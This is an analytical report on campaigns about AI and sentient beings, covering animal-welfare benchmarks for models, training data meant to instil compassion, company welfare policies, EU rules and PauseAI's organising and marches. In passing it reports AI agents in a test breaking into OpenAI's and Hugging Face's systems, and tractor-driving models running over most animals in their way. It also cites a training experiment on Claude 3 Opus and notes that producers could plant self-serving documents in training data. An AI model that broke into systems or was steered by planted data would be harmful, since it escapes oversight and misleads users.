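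When the game's instructions told models that their morality counted towards the score, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals it met (three boars) and still harvested the most corn, while GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. Without that line, all six models that reason before answering ran over more than 84%. Even with the line, adding four points to the instructions about how the tractor drives raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 4% to 39%.

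Perhaps the models treated the tractors as a game and would be more careful with real ones. However, a real farmer's instructions would probably be about crops and driving, not morality. The tests also rank models differently. Of four models that took both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the trip-booking test and worst at sparing animals on the farm. A company that wanted to know how its model treats animals would need several tests, preferably ones close to the work the model will do.

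| Test | What the model does | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMA, first published scores | Answers a single question | GPT-4.1, 0.72 | Llama 3.1 8B, 0.555 |
| MANTA, May 2026 | Defends its position under pressure | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.760 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, 0.309 |
| Travel agent test, July 2026 | Books an outing | Claude Opus 4.8, 64.7% harmless | GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, 19% harmless |
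| HarvestBench, September 2026, with the morality line | Drives tractors | GPT-5.6 Terra, 0.4% of animals run over | GPT-4o mini, 98.8% run over |

### Training models to care

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared two kinds of training data that a company could use to try to improve its model's ANIMA score. They tested both on Llama 3.1 8B. One consisted of about 2,500 invented documents, such as policy memos, research abstracts and news stories, in which attention to animals' welfare leads to good results. The other consisted of a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The researchers then gave both models ordinary training unrelated to animals, as a company would, and measured their ANIMA scores along the way.

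| Ordinary training afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document group's 36-point lead fell to 6 points after training on 2,500 ordinary examples. After 5,000, the half-point difference was not statistically significant. AI companies use far more than 5,000 examples at this stage, though they could use far more documents too. The document group was also trained on about 27 times as much relevant text, so the experiment can't show that documents as such work better.

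The last row shows that ordinary training raised the question-and-answer group's score by about 11 points, even though none of it concerned animals. This is probably because the test partly rewards being good at answering questions. If so, the scores are also an imperfect measure of compassion.

Some other results were more encouraging. A model trained on the animal documents also showed more concern for humans than one trained on documents about urban density, and this difference survived later training. This finding rests on a 15-question test. Documents worked better when they claimed that AI assistants naturally care about animals than when they didn't mention AI. Later training on ordinary examples wore the documents' effect away, but training in which an automatic scorer rewards good answers did not do so to the same extent. Tice and colleagues, working separately, found that values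 learned from documents did last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the order of training explains the difference, because Tice and colleagues started with a model that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

In a funding request, CaML wrote that its improvements persist even after typical later training. The table does not support that claim for animals, and it is a better guide than the request for anyone deciding whether to fund or adopt the method.

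Companies may also object that the documents contain made-up facts. One memo credits a garden in Singapore with reducing the displacement of urban foxes by 65%, and many cite Berkeley research showing that helpful AI systems develop empathy for other species. A company that wants its models to be honest may not want to teach them compassion through false reports. CaML could instead use true accounts or obvious fiction, but it would have to show that these work just as well.

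Advocates can also try to influence training data without a company's help, because models learn from public text. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examined which kinds of wording change a model's views on animals. A summary for advocates recommends stating a moral position outright and avoiding hedges and very concrete sensory description. This advice is easy to follow, but it may make the writing worse for human readers, who often learn more from a description of an animal shed than from an opinion about it.

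### What companies have adopted

Anthropic has gone furthest on the welfare of AI systems. It hired Kyle Fish to work on this in 2024 and announced a model welfare research programme in April 2025. That August it gave two Claude models the ability to end a conversation when a user is persistently abusive. In November it promised to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every model it releases publicly, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. These steps take few resources and do not depend on Claude being sentient, so they fit the precautionary argument well.

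Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Eleos interviewed the model about its experiences and preferences. The model's answers changed with how the interviewer framed the questions, and Eleos warned that such reports are not enough to establish what a model feels, if it feels anything. The evaluation is more useful as a precedent. Anthropic published the findings, which makes it easier to ask other companies to let outside groups examine a model's possible welfare before release and to publish the results.

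There is some evidence that advocacy contributed to Anthropic's policies. Fish co-wrote *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* with nine others, and Anthropic has since done some of what it recommended. But Anthropic has said that it supported an early project on which the report was based. The company was evidently interested before the report came out, so the report may have influenced which steps it took more than its decision to act at all.

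Other companies have done less. In its 2025 public guidance, OpenAI told its models not to make confident claims either way about whether they are conscious, which matches one of the report's recommendations. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft argued the same year that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person, and called research on AI welfare premature and dangerous.

The clearest policy on animals is Anthropic's description of Claude's values, which mentions their welfare. This is harder to connect to any advocate. CaML's *What Others Say* quotes praise from an unnamed technical employee at a leading AI company, which shows that CaML has reached someone there but not that the company has used its work. Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, months before CaML's team formed, also already showed some concern for animals. Luong and colleagues mention a well-known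 experiment on the model that relied on this concern.

The benchmarks have made more definite progress. ANIMA and the travel agent test are now part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of tests maintained by the British government's AI Security Institute, so any company that uses the collection can run them with little effort. The next sign of progress would be a company publishing its score or, better, changing a model because of it.

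### Three words in the EU's code of practice

The animal advocates' most concrete success with a regulator concerns the European Union's AI Act, which places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. A code of practice explains how to meet those duties. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) describes the code as key to implementing the Act and hotly debated.

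Independent experts drafted the chapter on safety and security over nine months. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they took several rounds of comments from companies, civil society and other specialists. Constance Li credits a few advocates with using this process to get animals included in the chapter. Her account is plausible, but she leads a group in the same field, and the drafters have not publicly explained why they chose the wording.

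The third draft of the Code of Practice for GPAI, in March 2025, put some risks in a separate appendix for "potential consideration". The Center for Democracy and Technology published a joint letter in which civil-society groups objected to the draft's treatment of risks to fundamental rights (CDT, 2025). The final code came out on 10 July 2025, and its Appendix 1.1 includes "non-human welfare" in a list of examples alongside the environment, economic security, privacy and non-discrimination (*Code of Practice for GPAI*, 2025).

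1. A company that signs the code draws on the examples when it lists the risks that its model might pose.
2. It then decides which of these are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely.
3. It must analyse the systemic risks and keep them to an acceptable level.

The code lists four risks as systemic for every company that signs it: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Non-human welfare is not among them, so Brazilek and colleagues overstate the code when they write in the travel agent paper that it identifies non-human welfare as a systemic risk. A company could note that its model might affect animals, conclude that this risk is unrelated to advanced capabilities, and consider it no further. That conclusion would often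 be easy to defend, because weaker models also book harmful outings.

The code is also voluntary. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that companies that decline to sign must show another way that they comply with the Act, and may face closer scrutiny. The drafters expected the safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, but those companies make the models that most people use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may shape expectations outside Europe too.

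This is a good result for a few volunteers' work. An employee who wants to run an animal welfare test can now point to a document her company has signed. But the wording will have little effect unless someone follows up, for example by asking each signatory what it wrote about non-human welfare when it drew up its list. The drafters recommended reviewing the code about every two years. If the Commission agrees, the next review could come in 2027, and advocates could prepare now by gathering evidence of harms that only advanced models can cause.

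Li's other example, the proposal to include animals in safety rules for self-driving cars, has some advantages over the code. A regulator could require cars to detect and avoid dogs or deer when it is safe, and an inspector could test whether they do. The rule would also help passengers, who can die in collisions with large animals. It would protect very few animals compared with the number on farms, which may be why some effective altruists were unimpressed. The better argument for the rule is that it would set a precedent for requiring machines to take animals into account. HarvestBench suggests that models need specific instructions to do so.

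### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI has used the same route on a much larger scale to try to prevent human extinction. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. Its staff ask each lawmaker they meet to support a public statement. According to ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), the British campaign first aimed to raise awareness and build a coalition, and conversations turned to a ban on superintelligence as lawmakers came to understand the issue.

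More than 110 British lawmakers have recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security. ControlAI had briefed about 140 lawmakers, and if most of the 110 were among them, it persuaded a high proportion of those it met. However, lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more sympathetic than the rest, and even if all 110 sit at Westminster, they make up less than a tenth of the members of the two Houses.

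ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In March 2026 the campaign's supporters proposed a cross-party amendment to a government bill in the House of Commons. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July the former Labour MP Luciana Berger was leading the effort in the Lords. In Canada, MPs and senators from several parties have signed a statement calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence and check that countries comply, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

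These results are much easier to check than a conversation with an AI company's employee, because the supporters' names and the debates are public, but none of them is a law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compared the campaign's recruitment of lawmakers with that of eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which preceded Britain's climate law. It concluded that further funding for the briefings is likely to be among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction seriously. The comparison measures how quickly campaigns win supporters, so it is weaker evidence of how often those supporters go on to pass a law. Some campaigners doubt that politicians will act on a briefing without support from voters.

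Sentience-focused groups could copy ControlAI's practice of making one clear request and recording who agrees to it. An animal group, for example, could ask lawmakers to support a review of the EU code. It should expect a lower success rate, because ControlAI can tell politicians that their own families are in danger, while an animal group has to ask them to spend time on animals, which many of their constituents eat and which cannot vote.

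### When meat producers lobby too

Meat producers can also talk to AI companies, and they have far more money than CaML. Food companies are potential customers, so AI companies have a commercial reason to listen to them. If advocates persuade an AI company to consult outside groups about how its models should treat animals, the company may consult farmers too, and could then adopt a policy that is worse for animals than no policy.

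The experiment on Claude 3 Opus used a scenario of this kind. The researchers told the model that Anthropic had partnered with a poultry company and would train it to play down the welfare of farmed chickens. The partnership was fictional, but a real one would not be technically difficult.

Producers could also use the advocates' methods. A trade association could generate thousands of documents in which cheap meat leads to good outcomes, or follow the advice in *Assert, don't describe* and fill its website with confident moral claims about feeding the world. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge that techniques for instilling good values can also instill bad ones, and they call for audits of training data and open disclosure of attempts to shape it.

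However, producers who expect AI to influence what people eat have good reason to approach AI companies whether or not advocates raise the subject first. They may not need to, since a poultry company that uses a model can write its own instructions for it. HarvestBench suggests that a few lines about the job are often enough to override a model's concern for animals.

Requests about what agents do are safer for advocates than requests that draw attention to what chatbots say, because models currently show less good behaviour in agent tasks that advocates could lose by speaking up. Nine of the ten models in the travel test chose harmful outings more often than not, and without a moral instruction, the models driving tractors ran over most of the animals in their way. In conversation, the better models already raise animal welfare unprompted and defend it under pressure, and a producer who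 noticed this might ask a company to stop it.

The success in Brussels may have been possible partly because it harmed nobody's interests. A meat company has no reason to lobby against three words in a list of examples, but it would have reason to oppose a rule about how AI may advise poultry farms. Early successes of this kind are weak evidence that larger requests will succeed.

Some requests are also harder for an opponent to reverse. If an advocate asks an AI company to have its models answer accurately when users ask how farms keep pigs, a producer would find it awkward to ask openly for inaccurate answers. The advocate can also ask the company to publish the values it trains into its models and the names of the outside groups that proposed them, so that a deal with a poultry company would come to light. A request to balance animal welfare against other interests is vaguer and leaves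 the balance to whoever lobbies hardest.

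## Building a mass public movement

PauseAI's leaders think so many good briefings about AI have led to so few binding rules because politicians can find a briefing convincing and still do nothing if no voters have asked them to act. In Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but told them she needed more public support. PauseAI is therefore trying to build a constituency of voters who care about the issue and whom politicians can see and count.

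Its leaders also think a large movement makes it safer for politicians to warn about superintelligence. A politician who gives that warning alone will look foolish if she is wrong, but she will stand out less if many others gave it too.

They accept that countries have agreed to hold back a technology without a mass movement, as with human cloning. They reply that the incentives to press on are much stronger this time. That seems right, since no large industry depended on cloning people, but it also makes cloning a poor precedent for the treaty PauseAI wants. Its leaders think such a treaty needs five things:

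1. public demand strong enough that leaders gain by signing
2. agreement among experts and officials that a pause is the responsible choice
3. enough political will in several major powers to make refusal unattractive
4. a technical and legal plan that is ready to use
5. people who are prepared to turn a sudden event, such as an AI accident, into political action.

PauseAI works to build public demand and political will, and to prepare for sudden events. It leaves expert agreement and the technical plan mostly to researchers and to lobbying groups such as ControlAI. It is weakest at building political will in the major powers, because it has no organised presence in Asia and a pause without China would probably not last.

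### How a chapter starts

New members usually find PauseAI online, fill in a form and get an invitation to its Discord server. According to PauseAI, volunteers then contact them and match them with a team that needs help. A member with no group nearby can start one. A local group is informal and needs only the approval of the national chapter or of PauseAI's organising director. A national chapter requires more work, for which PauseAI gives these steps:

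1. The founder emails PauseAI, which holds a first meeting and contacts everyone in the country who has already signed up.
2. The founding team writes a national strategy and chooses people to lead the chapter, its communications and its organising. One person can do more than one of these jobs.
3. The team adapts ready-made logos and flyers, and sets up a website, a group chat and one or two social media accounts.
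4. It recruits among AI safety groups, students, technology workers and climate campaigners, often at a launch event whose costs PauseAI can reimburse.
5. It signs a memorandum of understanding and becomes a chapter once PauseAI has approved its founding documents.

Each month a chapter should then hold a planning meeting and a social event, carry out one campaign action, collect at least 20 signatures for PauseAI's statement and sign up 5 to 20 new people, depending on its size. It should also hold a protest every three months. If it misses its targets for three months without explanation, the organising director contacts it, and it may become an informal community again. PauseAI treats the figures as goals and accepts that some chapters will miss them. An older PauseAI guide set no such targets.

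PauseAI expects to grow mainly by having organisers train other organisers. A chapter leader should teach the people around her to run events, then help the best of them lead their own groups. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to their city and helps them hand out flyers. The group then joins a monthly call with other groups. The national chapter suggests topics for the group's meetings and makes sure the group can survive if its leader leaves.

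PauseAI also trains organisers at conferences called PauseCon. About 60 volunteers attended the first, in London in June 2025, and about 80 people from fifteen countries attended the next, in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some of the Brussels attendees founded a Belgian chapter and began exploring lawsuits against governments for neglecting AI risk. But PauseAI's leaders say that some young groups collapsed when one or two volunteers got busy or moved away.

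### What the charter and the brand licence control

PauseAI is a federation. Under the charter that PauseAI Global (2026) published in March, its groups share a mission, values and a message but otherwise have considerable freedom. Each chapter adopts the federation's public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct, which it can add to but not contradict. For example, a French chapter can campaign in local elections, but it can't decide that a pause is unnecessary.

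The global organisation can enforce this mainly by revoking the brand licence that lets a chapter use PauseAI's name. PauseAI is also moving websites and social media accounts under central ownership, so that a chapter that lost its licence would lose them too. It had not finished by mid-2026. Local groups pass regional media requests to their national chapter, and important national ones go to PauseAI's communications director.

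A licence controls only the use of a name, so volunteers who left PauseAI could keep their friendships and mailing lists and start a similar group the next day. The licence also binds only members of the federation, so PauseAI could not close down PauseAI US, though it could publicly withdraw its endorsement, as the discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* records.

### The research on recruitment

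PauseAI's leaders base their plans on several studies of how movements grow. In 1980 the sociologists David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson found that movements recruit mainly through people their members already know. One exception was the Hare Krishna movement, which expected members to give up most outside ties and recruited largely among strangers in public places.

In the summer of 1964, volunteers, most of them students from the North, went to Mississippi to help Black residents register to vote. The work was dangerous, and attackers murdered three civil rights workers as it began. Doug McAdam's 1986 study compared the applicants who went with those who withdrew after being accepted. Both groups believed strongly in civil rights, but those who went had closer ties to other volunteers, belonged to more organisations and had more experience of civil rights work.

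This suggests that convincing someone that AI could kill everyone may not be enough to get her to a protest. She is more likely to go if a friend is going. Friends may have less influence on who joins a march in London, because marching there is far safer than registering voters in Mississippi was.

Damon Centola's *How Behavior Spreads* (2018) helps explain why friends matter. News can spread through a single contact, but people often need to see several contacts do something difficult or unusual before they do it themselves. Centola calls this complex contagion. In one of his experiments, members of an online health community heard when their assigned contacts signed up for a health forum. About 54% signed up where contacts were connected to one another, compared with 38% where the connections were random. People in the connected groups tended to hear from several contacts. Signing up for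 a forum takes much less effort than joining a protest, so the experiment supports the general idea better than any particular prediction about PauseAI.

Hahrie Han's *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) compared more and less active local branches of two American associations, one of environmentalists and one of doctors. The less active branches either relied on a few people working alone or asked many people for small favours. The most active branches also gave members real responsibility, trained them and built relationships among them. PauseAI tries to do the same by giving volunteers clearly defined work of their own.

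These studies support PauseAI's use of local groups, but they don't show that such groups can grow fast enough. PauseAI wants to reach a critical mass in two to three years, but trusting relationships take time to build. Its leaders think it is short of organisers rather than willing people, since about two hundred people a month apply to volunteer and some groups can't absorb them all.

Charles Tilly, a historical sociologist, studied how movements impress the people in power. He identified four qualities that they try to display:

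| Quality | Meaning | Example in a campaign about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Supporters seem respectable and serious | A group of professors signs a statement |
| Unity | They ask for the same thing | Everyone carries a placard calling for a pause |
| Numbers | There are many of them | Ten thousand people write to their representatives |
| Commitment | They will accept some cost or effort | They travel across the country to march |

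These qualities can conflict. A march that welcomes everyone with a complaint about AI will have more people but less unity. More people will send a letter if it takes only a minute, but each letter will show less commitment.

### Letters in under a minute

PauseAI's letter-writing tool is an example of that second conflict. In 2026 the federation began using Activoice, a platform for contacting politicians and other decision-makers. According to Activoice's *Introduction*, an organisation sets a campaign's goal and recipients. The platform uses a supporter's location to find her representatives, and an AI model writes a message adapted to each one. She can then send it by email, and some campaigns also use phone calls or social media. PauseAI says sending an email takes less than a minute. The first campaign also gave PauseAI its first reliable figures on how many people took part.

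PauseAI's leaders argue that politicians care less about how well a letter reads than about how many voters write and how much effort they make. A letter should show that the sender took the time to find out who represents them and think about what to say, but Activoice does both for them. A politician's assistant who opens a hundred such letters may reasonably decide that the senders don't care very much. An assistant who learns that AI wrote the letters may also trust the campaign less, particularly since PauseAI warns that AI could manipulate the public.

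Another PauseAI tool, the *Email Builder*, takes more work to use. Users choose a concern and a request, and the page gives them a draft that they can edit. They have to fill in the politician's name, and PauseAI suggests in the instructions that they explain why the issue matters to them. In the standard draft, they ask the politician to work towards treaty negotiations on controlling the computing power used for AI.

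PauseAI UK goes further by asking supporters to request a meeting. *Possible mistake EAs are making* is a first-hand account from someone who had never contacted a member of parliament and was daunted by the idea, but found the process surprisingly smooth with PauseAI UK's email builder, policy briefing and open letter. This seems a better use of such a tool, because it helps a nervous beginner do something that still takes effort. Five voters in a politician's office are also harder to ignore than an email.

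### What the chapters have achieved

PauseAI has more than fifteen national groups, which together had spent less than $600,000 by mid-2026. Their results vary considerably by country.

| Place | Main results reported by PauseAI |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 60 politicians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind; helped organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety |
| France | More than 100 paying members and its own paid staff; ten new local groups in about six months; demonstrations in three cities at once |
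| Germany | Briefings for more than 40 members of the Bundestag; 152 professors signed a call for limits on dangerous AI |
| Belgium | A conference in the European Parliament that eight of its members attended; a new national chapter |
| Czechia | The country's largest AI safety events of 2026 |

Twelve chapters also ran a joint campaign around the AI summit in India, sending thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. In France, supporters of a later campaign about jobs sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 emails or more, enough for about one to each of the 925 members of parliament. This is a useful start, but far from the steady pressure PauseAI hopes to create.

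PauseAI's British letter of August 2025 may have changed Google DeepMind's behaviour. The signatories complained that the company had broken its safety commitments, and press coverage established that it had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. *One year of PauseAI UK* notes that the institute tested Gemini 3 Pro before its release a few months later. The timing fits PauseAI's account, but Google may have planned to give access anyway.

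Most of these results came from small groups of capable volunteers working with politicians and professors, so they resemble ControlAI's results more than those of a mass movement. PauseAI UK wants 10,000 dedicated volunteers, or about fifteen in each British constituency. Even if all two hundred people who apply worldwide each month lived in Britain and stayed involved, recruiting that many would take more than four years.

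### The marches of 2026

Marches are the easiest test of whether PauseAI and similar groups can bring large numbers of people together. PauseAI UK organised the February march in London with Pull the Plug, a new campaign that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported about 300 people at the march's peak, and PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300 marchers. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day, including those at a discussion afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer, described thousands, far more than the other counts.

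Michaël Trazzi, the organiser of Stop the AI Race, said that nearly 200 people marched in San Francisco in March. Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026) reported about 400 people at the group's July march, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported just over 200. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported only dozens at the group's September march.

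On 20 October, about two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The rally was part of a walkout that the new non-profit Irreplaceable organised in 50 American cities and colleges. Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and trade unions. An organiser from Stop the AI Race spoke at the rally, but neither that group nor PauseAI organised it.

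Stop the AI Race held its next demonstrations in about twenty cities on 14 November. About 150 people took part in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, which used reporting by news agency AFP. PauseAI's French chapter spoke for the Paris marchers.

PauseAI UK held a separate march in London a week later. Yeni Şafak reported that hundreds of people attended, while ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) and Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) put the number at about 1,000. According to Mills, PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. Pull the Plug then led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December.

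| Date | Place | Main organiser | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | About 300 |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Just over 200 to about 400 |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Dozens |
| 20 October | San Francisco | Irreplaceable | About two dozen |
| 14 November | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 |
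| 21 November | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds to about 1,000 |
| 5 December | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The protests seem to be growing in London but not in San Francisco. The September and October events in San Francisco took place on working days, which may explain some of the difference, but even the Saturday rally in November was smaller than the ones in March and July. Holding rallies in twenty cities at once may also have kept some people from travelling to San Francisco.

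*One year of PauseAI UK* estimated that attendance at its protests doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would grow from 300 in late February to about 700 in late November. A turnout of 1,000 in November would mean faster growth than expected, and one of only 400 would mean much slower growth. Even starting from 1,000, it would take nearly six years at the same rate to reach the million marchers that PauseAI UK imagines in one of its plans. The plan therefore relies on an AI disaster to bring in large numbers suddenly.

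Events may already explain some of the growth. In July, AI agents in an internal test broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, and an AI-enabled cyberattack on a British government department added to the political debate in the autumn. PauseAI's leaders would see this as support for their strategy, since they want an organisation ready before public concern rises. But these events make it harder to tell how much of the turnout came from months of training and organising rather than from the news.

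### How the message drifts

A movement's message drifts when the public hears something other than what its organisers demand. Fast growth makes this more likely, because new supporters bring their own concerns. At the February march in London, the official demand was that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause. But Transformer found marchers more worried about water use, data centres, corporate power or the theft of artists' work. One speaker, an academic who had won a court case against Apple over its app store, hardly mentioned AI.

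PauseAI's leaders say that in the discussion after the march, people who had come because of present-day harms ended up supporting a pause. But one marcher recalled that half of the six or so people at his table were mainly worried about extinction, and the final summary included it as one item in a long list. People at another table reported that they could all agree users should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. He thought most of the speeches expressed a general dislike of big technology companies, and said he would probably not attend another march that PauseAI organised with a group he disliked.

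A narrow demand can attract people whom a broad one would put off. In July, Stop the AI Race kept to its demand that company heads commit to a conditional pause. Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined the march because of this demand and would have stayed away from one against AI in general. It is also easy to check whether the demand has been met. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in January about a collective pause, he answered, "I think so." Campaigners can now ask him for a firmer answer.

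Even so, some people at the same march carried signs about "slop" (low-quality AI content) or complained about rents and job losses. By September the group was also asking for a global treaty, for San Francisco to declare a local AI emergency, and for employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to resign. On 14 November it concentrated on a treaty again and asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet, to ban superintelligence.

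The change from companies to governments made sense. A former software engineer at the November rally explained in Zougla.gr (2026) that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gets ahead, and if only the United States slows down, China gets ahead. But the change made the group's demand less simple, because a treaty needs negotiators, inspectors and years of work, while the head of a company can make a promise in one sentence.

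Politicians also hear from several groups at once. On 14 November, marchers asked for a treaty banning superintelligence. A week later, PauseAI UK demanded a pause in developing advanced AI. On 5 December, according to Anews' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Pull the Plug asked for "people-led regulation", and some of its marchers were marching against new data centres near their homes. A minister could respond to all these demands by tightening planning rules for data centres, without restricting the development of superintelligence.

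PauseAI tries to prevent this partly through its name, which would make it awkward to stop asking for a pause even if a softer demand would win more allies. Its leaders also want chapters to use similar language, and they present job losses, autonomous weapons and extinction as stages of the same problem. A 2026 campaign, "AI is not just coming for your job", for example, starts with a familiar worry and then raises the larger danger. It may bring in more people, but some will probably care only about their jobs, and PauseAI may lose them if a government offers generous unemployment benefits instead of a pause.

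### Violence and the "anti-technology" label

A single violent supporter could damage the movement more than a confused message. PauseAI's leaders think the harm would be catastrophic unless they responded quickly. They have promised to publicly disown any group that advocates violence and refuse to work with it. Under PauseAI's protest code, marchers pledge to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey the law, report anyone who breaks the rules, and focus on practical solutions instead of doom. The focus on solutions is sensible because terrified people who see nothing useful to do may be more likely to act recklessly.

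PauseAI promises to obey the law, whereas Stop AI's members deliberately block doors. At a protest outside OpenAI in February 2025, police arrested three people for trespassing after they allegedly refused to leave, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Sitting in a doorway is peaceful, but a politician who wants to avoid all these groups may not distinguish it from violence.

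PauseAI has less control over people who just turn up at a march. In February, some of the London crowd chanted that CEOs and "techbros" should go "back in the basement". Volunteers in PauseAI UK's group chat then argued at length about whether the word "techbro" helped their cause. The chant fits poorly with PauseAI's code, which asks marchers to avoid derogatory remarks, though it was hardly violent. In San Francisco in July, Trazzi himself led obscene chants about the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. PauseAI's code did not apply there, but people watching the news may not know these are different groups.

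The charter also states that PauseAI is not against technology and does not want AI development to stop permanently. PauseAI's leaders fear that respectable supporters will stay away if people see it as a modern version of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. They say parts of the AI industry already portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign agents. They therefore avoid associating themselves with general hostility to AI.

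PauseAI's refusal to ally itself with anti-AI feeling is difficult to combine with large joint marches. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, who uses technology in her own work, found the February placards thoughtful rather than anti-technology. But one marcher had made a flag calling AI the thief of everything, and others doubted that most people needed AI tools. Someone who wants to ban most uses of AI can march with someone who wants only to pause the most powerful systems, but they will disagree about what the law should prohibit. PauseAI's position will become harder to maintain if anti-AI feeling is what brings most people to the marches.

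Campaigns can avoid small or confused marches by waiting. The *March to Stop Superintelligence*, run by the team behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is collecting pledges for a march in Washington whose only aim is an international treaty. It plans to set a date only after 100,000 people have pledged. This removes the risk of an embarrassing turnout, but supporters don't learn to organise marches while they wait.

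### Why the sentience-focused groups have no PauseAI

No sentience-focused group has anything like PauseAI's network of chapters. One reason is that animals and digital minds cannot protest for themselves, so groups concerned with them have to ask people to act on others' behalf. PauseAI's leaders believe that movements of people defending themselves usually grow larger than movements on behalf of others, and they expect their own to grow as more people feel threatened. Animal groups can't count on more people feeling personally threatened, although some advocates try to bring this about by appealing to human self-interest.

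The recruitment studies suggest that people often need encouragement from several friends before they take an unusual public position. This is another obstacle, because few people know even one person who worries about the welfare of software. Animal advocates face less of a problem, since they already have local groups and organise marches. They could bring AI into their existing campaigns, for example by asking a supermarket not to buy from farms that use AI to pack in more chickens.

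They would also need to agree on what to ask for. "Pause AI" and "Make AI go well for all sentient beings" both fit on a placard, but a government could in principle do the first, while a minister who agreed with the second would not know what to do. This lack of a clear demand is probably the best reason for the sentience-focused groups' present restraint. Constance Li's preference for building up a small community before inviting crowds makes sense while its members are still working out their demands, but becomes harder to justify once they have some. They already have a few modest ones, such as animal welfare tests for AI agents, though these are easier to pursue in meetings than through public protest.

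The groups have made some efforts to reach the public, such as Animal Ethics' film *AI & Animals*, which requires no technical knowledge and which other animal groups can use in their own work. But films are much better at spreading an idea than at getting people to act on it together. Someone who watches the film alone and wants to help has no local group to join. Animal charities could get more from it by showing it at their meetings and giving viewers something to do afterwards, as PauseAI does with its talks.

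Campaigners for AI rights have gone to the public more directly. Michael Samadi, a businessman in Texas, founded the United Foundation of AI Rights (UFAIR) with a chatbot called Maya. UFAIR wants to protect AI systems from deletion and forced obedience in case some of them are conscious, and it counts several chatbots among its leaders. Having chatbots as leaders attracts journalists, but it probably reduces the campaign's worthiness in Tilly's sense. As Eleos's interview with Claude suggested, a chatbot's request for rights is very weak evidence that it wants or needs them.

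The Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network (SAPAN) uses more conventional methods. It assesses how well governments have prepared for the possibility of sentient AI and encourages supporters to contact their legislators. Its requests are easier for politicians to take seriously, but it has the same problem as PauseAI on a smaller scale. Politicians can easily ignore a few letters about a subject most voters have never considered.

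Joining other people's marches would take fewer resources than building a separate movement. In February, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told the London crowd that they had come because of different concerns, and named safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity. His list did not include animals or digital minds. An animal group could have brought a banner about AI on factory farms and fifty people, a noticeable share of a crowd of 300. PauseAI might have welcomed the extra people, but it would have had one more cause to fit around its demand for a pause.

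## What the public believes and what protest does

PauseAI's plan assumes that many people already agree with it and mainly need organising. In the United States, where most of the polling takes place, a majority wants AI to slow down. But far fewer rank AI among the problems that matter most to them. Pollsters have seldom asked how AI should treat animals.

### Whether AI is developing too fast

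In the latest AP-NORC poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

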